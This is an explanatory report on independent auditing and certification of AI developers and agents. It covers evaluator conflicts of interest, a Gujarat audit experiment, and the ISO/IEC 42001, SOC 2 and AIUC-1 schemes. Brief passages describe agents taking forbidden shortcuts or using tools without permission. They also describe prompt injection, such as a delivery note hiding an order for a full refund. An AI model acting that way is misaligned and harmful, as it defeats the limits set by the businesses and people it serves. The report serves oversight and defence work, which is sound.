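The competence rules suit a company that uses AI to screen loan applications better than one that trains frontier models. An auditor could meet all of them without having tried to break a model's safeguards or tested whether a model could help someone make a weapon. The certifier must set further criteria for each client's technical area, and a careful one would ask for that experience before accepting Ashdown. A less careful certifier could decide that a year of work on customer chatbots was relevant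 enough. The accreditation body would then have to notice that the auditor lacked the right experience, which it could do only if it had technical experts of its own.

### The evaluators' own standard

Technical evaluators have begun to write the standards that govern them, much as accountants wrote their own early standards. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations, published AEF-1 in December 2025. Transluce, which founded and chairs the forum, describes AEF-1 in *Governance* as a standard and checklist for independent third-party evaluations.

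The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) adds conditions for evaluators who work inside a developer. AI companies should not own or govern such an evaluator, and the evaluator should have no other significant business with the company. No payment or reward should depend on the findings. The forum also asks companies to use several evaluators with different expertise and to let them publish their disagreements. A second opinion would be particularly useful where the evidence requires judgement, as with METR's estimates.

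In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1 leaves large gaps. Its check on employment, he says, misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and it requires disclosure of ownership by a competitor but does not expressly ban control by one. He gives the hypothetical example of an evaluator whose sister runs the AI company he is evaluating. Their father has invested in the company and funds the evaluator through his charity. During the evaluation, the sister offers her brother a job at four times his salary.

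Some of these gaps would be easy to close. AEF-1 could, for instance, require evaluators to report job offers and bar them from negotiating any until they have published their findings. Bak-Coleman's objection about future access is harder to meet, because an evaluator who expects to need the same developer's permission next year has a reason to stay on good terms with it, even after declaring that interest.

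The EU's AI Office held a workshop on who is qualified to evaluate AI models and published a report, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The EU's Code of Practice excuses a developer that cannot find a qualified evaluator, so a very strict definition of "qualified" could leave more models without an outside test.

### A small field with very large clients

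Developers most often turn to a handful of small evaluators, mostly nonprofits, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). When Apollo Research agreed in November to assess OpenAI's models from inside the company, it planned a team of six for four months, or two person-years if all six work full time, thezvi reports. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* repeats an estimate from a film, *The AI Doc*, that more than 20,000 people work on artificial general intelligence and fewer than 200 focus on AI safety. The estimate is rough and doesn't count auditors separately, but it suggests that auditors have few people to recruit from.

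The main shortage is of people. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said it was struggling to hire enough researchers despite the money it had raised. Developers compete for the same people and can pay them much more. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* puts the median salaries of American professors of philosophy, political science and economics at $80,000 to $124,000, and says an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much. Developers can also offer a close view of the newest models, which some experts may value more than the salary.

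The work is also becoming more expensive. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues report in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that testing several agents on one benchmark cost tens of thousands of dollars in computing credits, not counting engineers' time. Evaluators must now examine the full record of an agent's actions, not just its final answer, because the agent may have taken a forbidden shortcut. They increasingly use other AI systems, which also have to be checked, to read these records.

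These sums are small for a leading developer. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, put the capital spending of top AI companies at $19 billion to $100 billion each. A contribution of 0.05% of that would be about $10 million to $50 million. Even $10 million could pay for several AAL-2 audits, at $1 million or more each, but it could not quickly increase the number of people able to carry them out.

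Large professional firms can add staff faster than a nonprofit can. Anthropic chose one, the consulting company Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. According to Tom's Guide, Accenture's AI unit Faculty leads the evaluation, and Anthropic and Accenture each plan to spend $1 billion or more on AI safety within five years. Anthropic pays for the evaluation directly. The two companies have also run a joint business group since December 2025, which appears to conflict with the forum's condition that an embedded evaluator have no other significant business with the developer.

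### How an auditor can come to depend on a client

The usual warning is Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. Koivula and Tlaie recount that it earned millions from Enron in consulting fees and ignored signs of fraud. The pressure on an AI auditor could be less dramatic. Suppose an evaluation firm earns $5 million a year, of which $2 million comes from one client, Ashdown. Even without a threat from Ashdown, the firm's partners know that an adverse opinion could cost them two fifths of their income, because Ashdown can choose another auditor next year.

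Giving advice also creates a conflict of interest. If the firm had recommended the 20 addresses for Ashdown's connection test, it would have to criticise its own work to report that the list left out an important server. The ban on consulting in ISO/IEC 42006 addresses this problem, but it doesn't apply to technical evaluators that don't issue certificates. Evaluators learn a lot about why safeguards fail, so developers will naturally ask them how to fix the faults they find. Evaluators can describe a fault and how they found it, but if they design the repair, someone else should audit it.

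Individual auditors can have their own conflicts of interest. Many people with the right skills used to work for AI companies, and Koivula and Tlaie point out that they may hold shares they cannot sell for some time. An evaluator with such shares could lose money by delaying a release. Others may hope to join the company they audit. California's AB 1405 restricts recent moves from the client to the auditor, but not moves from the auditor to the client after the audit.

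Former employees also know a developer's weak points, so a ban on all of them would exclude some of the best auditors. Barnes worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before she founded METR. A past job is a much weaker conflict of interest than shares or a pending job offer, and an audit firm can manage it by assigning the former employee to a different client for a while.

Evaluators who charge no fee avoid one pressure but still face others. NPR describes a lopsided relationship in which evaluators work without uniform rules. A nonprofit has nothing to evaluate if a developer denies it access. Evaluators also rely on employees who are willing to talk, and OpenAI is in dispute with two dismissed employees over their contact with evaluators. Evaluators who work at the developer's office may also become less independent. Chiodo describes auditors who join the staff for Friday drinks and find it hard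 to criticise people who have almost become friends, and the legal scholar Lilian Edwards calls the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture".

Donors can have interests too. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, reports that many of the forum's members share advisers, board members and money from charities linked to *effective altruism*, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He considers them too close to the AI industry. Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, reports that Trump administration officials, by contrast, distrusted many evaluators because the movement's supporters generally favour slowing AI development. Neither complaint is evidence that a particular finding was wrong, but a field with a few like-minded donors is easy to attack from both sides. *Toward a better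 evaluations ecosystem* proposes that no evaluator depend on a single funder and that AI companies hold no seats on evaluators' boards.

### An experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether payment rules change what auditors report comes from factories in Gujarat, India. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the state's environmental regulator. The state required certain industrial plants to have an outside auditor measure their pollution every year and report to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its auditor.

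The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. The researchers randomly selected about half of them for a new system, which made several changes together:

1. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. The auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of payment from the plant.
3. Independent technical staff made *back-checks*, returning to a random selection of plants to repeat the auditors' measurements.
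4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The other plants kept the old system. The researchers made back-checks there too, to compare the auditors' reports with the truth in both groups.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the back-checks put the true figure at 59%. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, more than honest measurement would be likely to produce. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so a lack of competence cannot explain the difference.

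Plants under the new system also reduced their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the others (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings normally spread). Most of the reduction came from the plants that had polluted the most.

The changes were introduced together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed to the improvement. An AI scheme that copied only the central payment, for example, might achieve much less.

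### What would carry over to AI developers

The incentive is the same in both settings, because a company that picks and pays its auditor can favour a lenient one. The experiment is therefore good evidence against relying on professional standards alone to keep auditors honest, although its remedies are harder to copy.

Back-checks would work well for controls with good records. In the audit of the isolation control, the auditor repeated the connection test for 118 runs. If the auditor had hidden failures in ten of them, a second team that rechecked 24 of the runs at random would have about a 91% chance of finding at least one. Knowing this beforehand, the auditor would have a strong reason to report honestly.

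Repeat checks by a second team would work less well for judgements than for measurements. Two technicians who measure the same chimney on the same day should get similar numbers, but two teams of experts could honestly disagree about whether a safety case justifies its main claim. Paying auditors for agreeing with the second team might only teach them to guess its conclusion. A model in training also changes between visits, so the second team would need a saved copy of the version the first team tested.

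Random assignment depends on auditors being interchangeable. In Gujarat, hundreds of plants needed much the same measurements, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, and the few evaluators specialise. A random draw could send SecureBio, which tests biological capabilities, to inspect Ashdown's network. An outside body could instead choose from the qualified teams in each field, but some fields may have only one or two.

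Gujarat's plants were also under a legal duty, and the regulator received every report and could punish violations. A frontier developer under a voluntary scheme could reject the assigned auditor, restrict access or leave the scheme. Illinois will require an audit from 2028, but it lets the developer hire the auditor. Changing that rule would bring Illinois much closer to the Gujarat system.

### Comparing the remedies

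| Remedy | Pressure that it reduces | Main difficulty for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled funding | Fear of losing the client's fee | Companies may refuse to contribute or try to influence the fund |
| Assignment by a third party | Shopping for a lenient auditor | Few qualified auditors, and security vetting for each |
| Rotation | Long friendships and reliance on one client | New auditors must learn a complicated company from the beginning |
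| Disclosure | Hidden shares, contracts and job offers | Readers learn of a conflict but cannot remove it |
| Public inspection of auditors | Careless or dishonest work | Inspectors need expertise and access to secret material |
| Liability | Signing without enough evidence | Losses could exceed anything an auditor or insurer can pay |

Koivula and Tlaie propose that each leading company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI to a fund run by an independent nonprofit. The fund would select and pay the assessors, rotate them after a set period, and give them a protected way to report interference. The proposal combines pooled funding with assignment by a third party, two of the changes that Gujarat made together.

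They suggest that the Frontier Model Forum (2025), the leading developers' own industry body, should provide the initial funding. The forum already describes outside assessments as a way to confirm safety claims and add independence, so it has some reason to agree. But developers who finance a fund may expect a say in who qualifies for its money. The fund could also become nearly every evaluator's main customer, so a team that offended its managers would have no other major customer to turn to. Public appointments to the fund's board, a right of appeal and a legal duty to contribute would help.

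Rotation and pooled funding can offset each other's weaknesses only if the supply of auditors grows. With only three capable teams, the first would soon return to Ashdown, and a team that expects to return has a reason to soften its criticism. Until there are more auditors, it may be better to keep the audit organisation that understands the company and rotate the people who lead each audit.

Disclosure is the cheapest remedy and the quickest to adopt. Readers of an Accenture evaluation should know about Accenture's joint business with Anthropic. But people in Gujarat already knew that the plants paid the auditors, and the reports were still false. Disclosure helps most when readers can choose a different product or demand another audit.

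The United States responded to Enron partly by creating the PCAOB, which inspects accounting firms and examines how they carried out selected audits. An equivalent for AI could read the auditor's working papers and repeat some of the tests, much like a Gujarat back-check. The auditor would have to keep working papers, which the limits on note-taking and copying in Illinois might prevent. The papers could instead stay in a secure room on the developer's premises, outside the developer's control, until the inspector had seen them.

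Liability gives an auditor something to lose from a lenient report. ISO/IEC 42006 requires certifiers to have insurance, or an equivalent arrangement, in proportion to the turnover of the clients they certify. A small nonprofit might not be able to afford enough cover to certify a frontier developer, so the market might shift towards large firms with fewer technical specialists. Auditor liability would also do little about the worst cases, because an evaluator with a few dozen staff would go bankrupt long before it had compensated the victims of a catastrophe. Making the developer liable as well would help, because it would give the developer its own reason to want an audit that finds problems.

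### What two audit firms propose

In November 2026, people at two firms that sell audits of AI safety practices asked for rules on who may provide them. Desai proposes minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of conflicts, published methods and independent review of assessors' work. She wants assessors to disclose commercial relationships before the work begins, and she doubts the objectivity of a firm that helped design the controls it reviews. Reports should state what the assessors examined, left out and found.

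Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that a credible market protects both the public and careful auditors, who could otherwise be undercut by competitors. If one firm quotes Birchall $1 million for several months of work and another quotes $300,000 for three weeks, and both reports will satisfy the Accord, Birchall has little reason to pay more. Minimum standards would stop the cheaper firm from winning the contract by leaving out the difficult tests.

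Schellman and A-LIGN would also gain from rules modelled on the accreditations and procedures of established firms. Such rules could exclude a small group of specialists who are very good at breaking safeguards but have never audited a management system. A fairer rule would apply requirements to the team as a whole, as ISO/IEC 42006 does for much of the technical knowledge it requires, so that the specialists could work with an experienced auditor.

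Desai's measures would make poor audits easier to recognise, but they would still let the developer choose and pay its auditor, the arrangement under which Gujarat's auditors reported 7% instead of 59%. Independent quality review could partly compensate if the reviewers repeated a random sample of the tests and could bar a firm that had reported falsely. A review that only checked whether the paperwork was complete would probably have passed most of the false reports in Gujarat.

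## The certificates and reports now on sale

A company that sells an AI product can already buy three main kinds of outside assurance: a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a SOC 2 report, and a certificate under AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that appeared in 2025. (An *agent* takes actions, such as changing a booking or running code, as well as producing text.)

Suppose an online shop is buying an agent that answers customers and can refund up to $200 without approval. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would check whether the vendor has a process for identifying what could go wrong with refunds. A SOC 2 auditor could check who at the vendor can change the $200 limit. An AIUC-1 tester might try to talk the agent into refunding $2,000.

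| | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The company's system for managing its work on AI | Controls over a described system and the data in it | One AI agent and the controls around it |
| Examiner | A certification body | A licensed accountant | An auditor accredited by AIUC, and AIUC's own testers |
| Result | A certificate | An opinion, with test results in a Type 2 report | A certificate and an audit report |
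| What a buyer may infer | The vendor manages AI risks in an organised way, within the certificate's scope | The controls had a suitable design and, for Type 2, operated over the period | The agent met AIUC's requirements when the auditor and AIUC examined it |
| What remains open | How any particular product behaves | Often, whether the AI's answers and actions are right | Other agents, later versions and attacks that nobody tried |

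### A certificate for managing AI

ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to adopt an AI policy, make people responsible for it, assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on individuals and society, and correct the problems it finds. An annex lists controls, and the company must justify leaving any of them out. The certifier checks that the company has this management system and runs it.

The company still decides how much risk to accept. The refund agent's vendor might decide that one wrong refund in 200 is tolerable, monitor the rate every month and have an excellent management system. The shop might find that rate far too high, but it could not learn the rate from the certificate.

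Certifiers work under ISO/IEC 42006, which includes rules on competence and consulting. *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (2025), from the Estonian standards body EVS, explains that these audits can cover organisations that develop, deploy or offer AI systems. A developer of frontier models and a bank with a chatbot can therefore hold certificates to the same standard. A buyer needs to read the scope on the certificate, which may cover the whole company or only one product.

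### A SOC 2 report on an AI product

Voltaire sells software that writes letters to policyholders about their insurance claims and automatically cites the relevant policy wording. Voltaire (2026) announced in January that the audit firm A-LIGN had completed a SOC 2 Type 2 examination of its platform. Its chief executive said the platform met requirements for security, availability and confidentiality, but did not mention processing integrity, the SOC 2 category that covers whether a system's processing is complete and accurate. If the report covers only the three categories he named, an insurer can infer that Voltaire had working controls to protect the insurer's claims data, but would learn little about whether the letters cite the right clause.

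The announcement also calls the result a "certification" and refers to "compliance". A SOC 2 report is not a certification, and SOC 2 examinations never use the term "compliance", as Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility* points out. Only specified parties who know enough about the system may use the report.

An accountant can already examine some AI matters under the existing criteria. State of AI, an online reference site, lists nine gaps that auditors were reportedly flagging in 2026. Some companies put new models into service without the usual approval for changes. Others could not trace a model's version to its training data, or left the model's supplier off their list of subcontractors. That omission would matter to the online shop, because its customers' messages might be going to a company the shop had never heard of.

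The AICPA now proposes to address AI more directly. In October 2026 it published a draft revision of the SOC 2 criteria, with comments due by 15 January 2027. As Umesh (2026), in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, reports, the draft adds points of focus on seven subjects:

- AI governance;
- model monitoring;
- prompt manipulation, in which someone words a request so as to make the model misbehave;
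- data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful material in the data a model learns from;
- disclosure that AI produced an output;
- management of training data;
- risks from automated decisions.

*Points of focus* describe matters that a control might address to meet a criterion. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* explains that, under current guidance, a company's controls need not address every point as long as they materially meet the criterion. If the AICPA keeps this rule, an auditor could give a clean opinion on the refund agent's vendor even if the vendor had no specific control against prompt manipulation, though the auditor would have a reason to ask about it.

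If approved, the new criteria would apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, although companies could adopt them earlier. A Type 2 report on a full year under the new criteria might not reach customers until early 2029, by which time many of the agents now on sale will have changed several times.

### What frontier developers hold

State of AI records a SOC 2 Type 2 report for OpenAI covering January to June 2025, citing OpenAI's trust portal. It also states that OpenAI, Anthropic and the major cloud providers "hold or are pursuing" ISO/IEC 42001 certification as of April 2026. This wording does not show which of them had passed the audit and received a certificate by then.

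The scope matters even more for a frontier developer than for the refund agent's vendor. A SOC 2 report on a chatbot for business customers can support a claim about how the developer protects those customers' data. It would not cover how the developer tests an unreleased model or limits what its staff can do with one. A customer who wants assurance about the current service should also ask for a newer report, because OpenAI's report period ended more than a year before the release of GPT-6 Astra.

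An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could bear more directly on model safety if its scope included training and release decisions. The certifier would then check that the developer assesses the risks of those decisions and follows its own process. The developer would still choose its own danger thresholds, so Birchall could be certified with its lax threshold.

### How an agent gets an AIUC-1 certificate

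The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) is a start-up that sells certification and insurance for AI agents. Its standard has more than 50 controls in six domains (safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society), according to *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* by the cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser. To be certified, a vendor needs an audit by an accredited firm and technical tests by AIUC.

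One of the first assessments was of Cresta, whose AI platform handles customer service. The American accounting firm Sensiba, then only provisionally accredited by AIUC, audited Cresta while AIUC observed, which accreditors call a *witness audit*. Sensiba (2026) announced in November that it had gained full accreditation.

The vendor first chooses which agent to submit. Sensiba tells prospective clients that the auditor and vendor identify the product, the people responsible for it and how it works. Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one and which tools, data flows and uses to include. The refund agent's vendor could submit a version that answers questions but cannot issue refunds, and the resulting certificate could be accurate but almost useless to the shop.

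The auditor then collects evidence by reviewing the agent's production code, configuration and logs, as Sensiba did at Cresta. The Cloud Security Alliance lists requirements such as human review of outputs flagged as harmful, formal approvals, and plans for when the AI fails. For the refund agent, an auditor could compare a sample of payments with the agent's logs and check that someone approved every refund above $200. Logs and code from the live system are much better evidence than a written policy because they could show that engineers had turned off the limit during a busy week.

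AIUC tests the agent itself, using thousands of adversarial scenarios drawn from real incidents, according to Schellman (2026), the first firm AIUC authorised as an auditor. In a *prompt injection*, for example, an attacker hides instructions in text the agent will read, such as a delivery note that orders a full refund. Testers also check whether the agent invents facts or uses a tool without permission.

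If an agent withstood all 3,000 attacks in a test, the sampling formula from Ashdown's audit would put its failure rate at no more than about 0.1%. But the formula requires a random sample, and real attackers look for something the testers missed. Once one finds a trick that works, others can repeat it thousands of times.

The auditor reports to AIUC, which decides whether to issue the certificate. In Cresta's case, AIUC also tested the agent and judged the auditor. Accreditation bodies for ISO standards watch auditors at work too, but they do not test the client's product. Sensiba's announcement shows that AIUC was satisfied with the auditor, but it gives no results for Cresta's agent, such as how often it failed or what Cresta had to fix.

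CompliancePoint, a consultancy, estimates in *What is AIUC-1* that a company with AI governance already in place may need five to ten weeks to get certified. That is long enough to test an agent and read its old logs. But a control the vendor introduced for the assessment would have only a few weeks of records, much less than the operating history customers expect from a SOC 2 Type 2 report.

AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter, and the vendor has a full audit every year. The quarterly tests are an advantage over an annual certificate because vendors often replace the model that runs an agent. But if a vendor changed models the day after a test, the new version could run for almost three months before AIUC examined it. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. Buyers should also check which version of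 the standard the auditor used, because AIUC updates it every quarter, according to Sensiba.

Two of the controls concern severe harm. CompliancePoint summarises them as requirements to "implement or document" guardrails against cyberattacks and other catastrophic misuse. Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy some requirements in the safety and society domains, and tells buyers to ask what the testers did in those domains. A vendor that runs its agent on another company's model might be able to meet such a control by describing that company's safeguards without testing them.

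### The AICPA's joint offering

On 19 October 2026, the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering. *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) describes it as combined SOC 2 and AIUC-1 assurance for AI agents. According to Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026), the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents.

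The two products partly complement each other. For the refund agent, SOC 2 could cover who can change the limit and how the vendor protects customers' messages, while AIUC-1 could cover whether a customer can trick the agent into exceeding the limit. The buyer would have to check that both examined the same system. If the SOC 2 report covered only the vendor's main platform and the AIUC-1 certificate covered an agent that runs elsewhere, the SOC 2 report would not cover the controls on the agent's system.

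"Business risk" is also narrower than safety, because the worst harms from an agent would mostly fall on people with no contract with the shop or its vendor.

The AICPA's involvement gives AIUC-1 some of the authority it lacked. Zeltser notes that accredited bodies grant ISO/IEC 42001 certificates and the AICPA governs SOC 2, but AIUC accredits its own auditors. The partnership has not changed this, and two weeks after the announcement Sensiba still described AIUC as "the accrediting body".

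Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* warns accountants about contracts that give audit software companies more control over professional judgement or access to evidence, or make accountants more financially dependent on those companies. AIUC's role is different, but an AIUC-1 auditor depends on AIUC for accreditation and for the technical tests. An accountant who gave an opinion based on those tests would need enough access to judge them and enough freedom to disagree with AIUC about the result.

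### Demand from customers and insurers

Most of the demand comes from business customers. The Journal of Accountancy reports that many companies seek a SOC 2 report because a contract with a business partner requires one. Voltaire's customers are insurance companies that trust it with sensitive claims data. Schellman says buyers' individual risk assessments slow sales of AI products, and a certificate accepted by many buyers could replace some of these assessments. Zeltser says the clearest reason for a vendor to get AIUC-1 is that its buyers have begun to ask for it.

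AIUC has involved buyers in writing its standard. In February 2026, Schellman counted more than 60 corporate security leaders in the group that developed it, and KPMG put the number above 250 in a certification announcement. Under the IAASB's guidance, this counts in the standard's favour because people who will rely on the reports helped choose the criteria. However, membership does not show how many of these companies require the certificate, and security leaders represent their employers' interests, not the public's.

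The audit industry also buys certificates. Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI agents to accounting firms, announced in May that its agents had received AIUC-1 certification after an audit by Schellman. KPMG has a certificate for one of its AI capabilities. Accountants expect to sell more assurance too. In Lexpert's *Accountants can help allay privacy, bias, misuse issues arising from AI*, a representative of CPA Canada, the Canadian accountants' body, describes growing demand from "major players" for SOC-like assurance over AI. This is useful evidence of what accountants hear from clients, though it comes from people who hope to do the work.

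Insurers could create a different kind of demand for certification, because they have to pay when an agent they cover fails. They might charge less to cover certified agents or refuse to cover others. *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026) describes this as the idea behind AIUC, which has raised $40 million on the premise that a $20 coding agent can cause $200 million of damage. Neely, who advises companies on AI governance, argues that "the premium becomes the audit", because vendors would have to make their agents safer to get affordable cover.

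Other insurers are also beginning to cover AI explicitly. CFC added explicit AI cover to its intellectual-property policy in September, as part of a rollout it announced in June (Recamara, 2026, *CFC adds affirmative AI cover to its IP policy*). This shows that insurers see a market for AI cover, which they could offer with or without asking for a certificate.

### Whether certified agents cause fewer losses

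Neely's argument depends on certified agents failing less often, or less expensively, than others. The announcements by Schellman and Sensiba describe how thorough the assessments are, but neither they nor Neely gives figures on later incidents or insurance claims. The first outside auditor was authorised only in February 2026, so there has been little time to collect any.

A useful comparison would also need many agents. If 2% of uncertified agents caused a claim in a year and certification halved the rate, researchers would need about 2,300 agents in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to account for which vendors seek certification, because careful vendors are more likely to do so and might have fewer claims even if certification had no effect.

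AIUC could learn something sooner from near misses, such as new faults that its quarterly tests find in certified agents. If it published how often the tests find them, buyers could see whether agents stay as safe as they were when certified. Until someone collects such figures, insurers have to price cover largely by judgement, so a low premium is weak evidence that an agent is safe.

### AIUC's several roles

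Zeltser's most serious concern is that AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance that certification makes possible. He cites Zack Korman's argument that this creates conflicts of interest at every step. AIUC earns more if more vendors pass, and it could adjust the standard or the tests to help them. The vendor also chooses and pays its auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business.

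Zeltser considers credit ratings the closest precedent. Bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds, which contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them the opposite incentive, since losses on certified agents would cost AIUC money. AIUC has a stronger argument than the rating agencies had, because the agencies did not insure the bonds they rated.

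How strong it is depends on who pays the claims. Suppose AIUC earned $50,000 from certifying an agent with a hidden weakness, and the weakness created a 1% yearly chance of a $10 million claim. (These figures are invented.)

| Arrangement | AIUC's expected yearly loss | Compared with the $50,000 fee |
|---|---:|---|
| AIUC insures the agent and bears the whole loss | $100,000 | AIUC would do better to refuse the certificate |
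| AIUC insures the agent, but other insurers bear 90% of the loss | $10,000 | AIUC profits from the certificate |
| The vendor does not buy insurance from AIUC | $0 | AIUC profits from the certificate |

A public failure would also damage AIUC's reputation, which gives it some reason to be strict in all three cases. But the policy's exclusions and limits weaken AIUC's financial incentive to be strict. If a policy paid at most $10 million, it would give AIUC no financial reason to distinguish between an agent that could cause $10 million of damage and one that could cause $10 billion. The insurance argument is therefore weaker for catastrophes than for ordinary commercial mistakes, such as wrong refunds.

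AIUC could make its reply more convincing by disclosing how much of the risk it keeps and what share of certified agents it insures. It could also let an outside body accredit auditors, as happens with ISO/IEC 42001. More audit firms are entering the market, including BSI and Coalfire (2026), which received provisional accreditation in May. This gives vendors more choice of auditor, but every vendor still has to get its tests and certificate from AIUC.

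### Unreliable SOC 2 reports

SOC 2 is much older than AIUC-1, and its recent troubles show how a well-known report can lose value. Dozens of software companies now help clients prepare for an examination by collecting evidence automatically. Some promise results in weeks or even hours and send clients to small audit firms that sign large numbers of reports, according to Journal of Accountancy. Terry O'Brien of Schellman says that any five reports from such a firm can be identical except for the client's logo. Schellman competes with these firms, but the AICPA has also become concerned.

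The AICPA runs a *peer review* system in which accountants inspect other firms' work. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* reports that a May 2026 alert told reviewers to watch for engagements with identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. Such engagements do not meet professional standards, because the auditor has not responded to each client's risks. A single report may look normal, so a reviewer who suspects a problem will often compare about five from different partners. The AICPA also planned to contact reviewers of firms with SOC 2 practices starting in June.

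The most prominent accusations concern Delve, a start-up that sells compliance software. In March 2026, the anonymous DeepDelver (2026) accused it in *Delve* of producing fake evidence and writing conclusions that audit firms merely approved. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) notes that the accusations cover ISO 27001 as well as SOC 2. According to Blasting News' *Delve sotto accusa per 'fake compliance'* (2026), the whistleblower is a former customer who claimed that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports used almost identical text.

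Delve calls the accusations misleading and inaccurate. It says that independent auditors, not Delve, issue the reports, and that customers choose their own auditor and use Delve's templates only to document their processes. Shared templates could explain some of the similar wording, but not the evidence of board meetings that, according to the whistleblower, never took place. The allegations remain disputed, and Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* cautions that nobody can tell how widespread such practices are.

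An honest auditor can reach the wrong conclusion if the client hides evidence. FedScoop's *DOJ says government contractor misled agencies about platform’s FedRAMP compliance* reports a December 2025 indictment involving FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services. Prosecutors allege that a former manager at a contractor hid a platform's missing access controls and monitoring from outside assessors, and told others to do the same during tests. The charges do not involve SOC 2 and no court has ruled on them, but a SOC 2 or AIUC-1 auditor could be deceived in the same way.

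Buyers can partly protect themselves. Mondaq suggests that they check which systems the report covers, when the auditor tested them, what has changed since, and whether the auditor had a conflict of interest. It adds that a claim of no incidents across dozens of organisations should make a reader curious. The shop could ask the refund agent's vendor for the auditor's test of the $200 limit, including how many refunds were sampled. If the report describes only a general policy on "appropriate access", the shop has learned very little about its refunds.

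Copied reports are harder for a buyer to detect. The shop will usually see only its own vendor's SOC 2 report, because the vendor may share it only with specified parties. The shop could not tell that 400 other companies had received the same text. A peer reviewer can compare SOC 2 reports with one another. AIUC is best placed to do the same for AIUC-1, and it also earns money from the certificates.

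## What trials at leading developers have shown

Researchers, a government and two frontier developers have tried forms of outside checking other than the certificates now on sale. The outsiders had very different levels of access and freedom to publish. None of the trials described here was an attestation in the strict sense, in which an independent practitioner concludes whether a developer's safety practices meet stated criteria.

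### A prototype tried on two ordinary systems

The most systematic trial did not involve a frontier developer. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, designed a method for outsiders to assess an AI system and then tried it on two systems already in progress or finished. They began with five requirements. An assessment should:

- examine both how a team built the system and how well it turned out;
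- cover every stage, from the first idea to monitoring, and everyone involved, from executives to the people affected;
- give the assessor clear instructions;
- recommend specific improvements;
- have evidence behind it that it is usable and effective.

The last requirement is often unmet. An earlier review cited by Kim and colleagues found that about two thirds of tools for responsible AI offered no such evidence.

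The assessor first identifies who filled each of six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and members of the affected community. The assessor then interviews these people and collects the data, code, models and documents. The assessor grades each part of the work from "Lagging" to "Industry-Leading" using a *maturity matrix*, a table that describes each grade. For example, a team is lagging if it never considered how people do the task today. The assessor grades the process separately from the outcome, so a team could plan carefully and still get a poor grade for a system that doesn't fit the organisation's work.

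Finally, the whole system receives one of four ratings. The lowest is for inadequate access and resembles an accountant's disclaimer of opinion. The other three depend on how far the system meets baseline expectations and best practice. Some of the wording is loose, such as one rating that allows "some room for improvement", and two assessors could easily disagree about how much that is. Several experts the researchers consulted also thought assessors' judgements might be inconsistent.

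The first test case was a tool that labelled business documents at a large private company, which had already abandoned it. The second, still in testing, was a tool to help a public agency allocate housing assistance. The researchers interviewed four people about the first and seven about the second, for one to two hours each. They also showed the method to six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance.

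The interviews revealed that the company had built the document tool partly because its leaders wanted to be seen doing something with AI, despite little evidence that it was technically feasible. One of its designers described "building something that no one was asking for". At the housing agency, an end-user wanted to know how the tool affected people later on but had no way to find out. Kim and colleagues conclude that assessors should start early, while a bad idea is still easy to drop and the people who proposed it are still there.

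These results are encouraging but limited. The researchers did not collect the systems' data, performance records or documentation, so they tested the half of their method that concerns process much better than the half that concerns outcomes. They also wrote the matrix partly from what they learned in the first case, so that case cannot independently confirm that the matrix works. They interviewed nobody from the affected communities. PwC, an accounting firm that could sell this kind of work, sponsored the university centre that helped to fund the study. (NIST also contributed.)

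In the comments that matter most for frontier developers, one expert said the method was less applicable to general-purpose AI, and another could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance. Two experts wanted assessors to have a continuing partnership with the developer, which would conflict with the usual rule that auditors must not audit their own advice.

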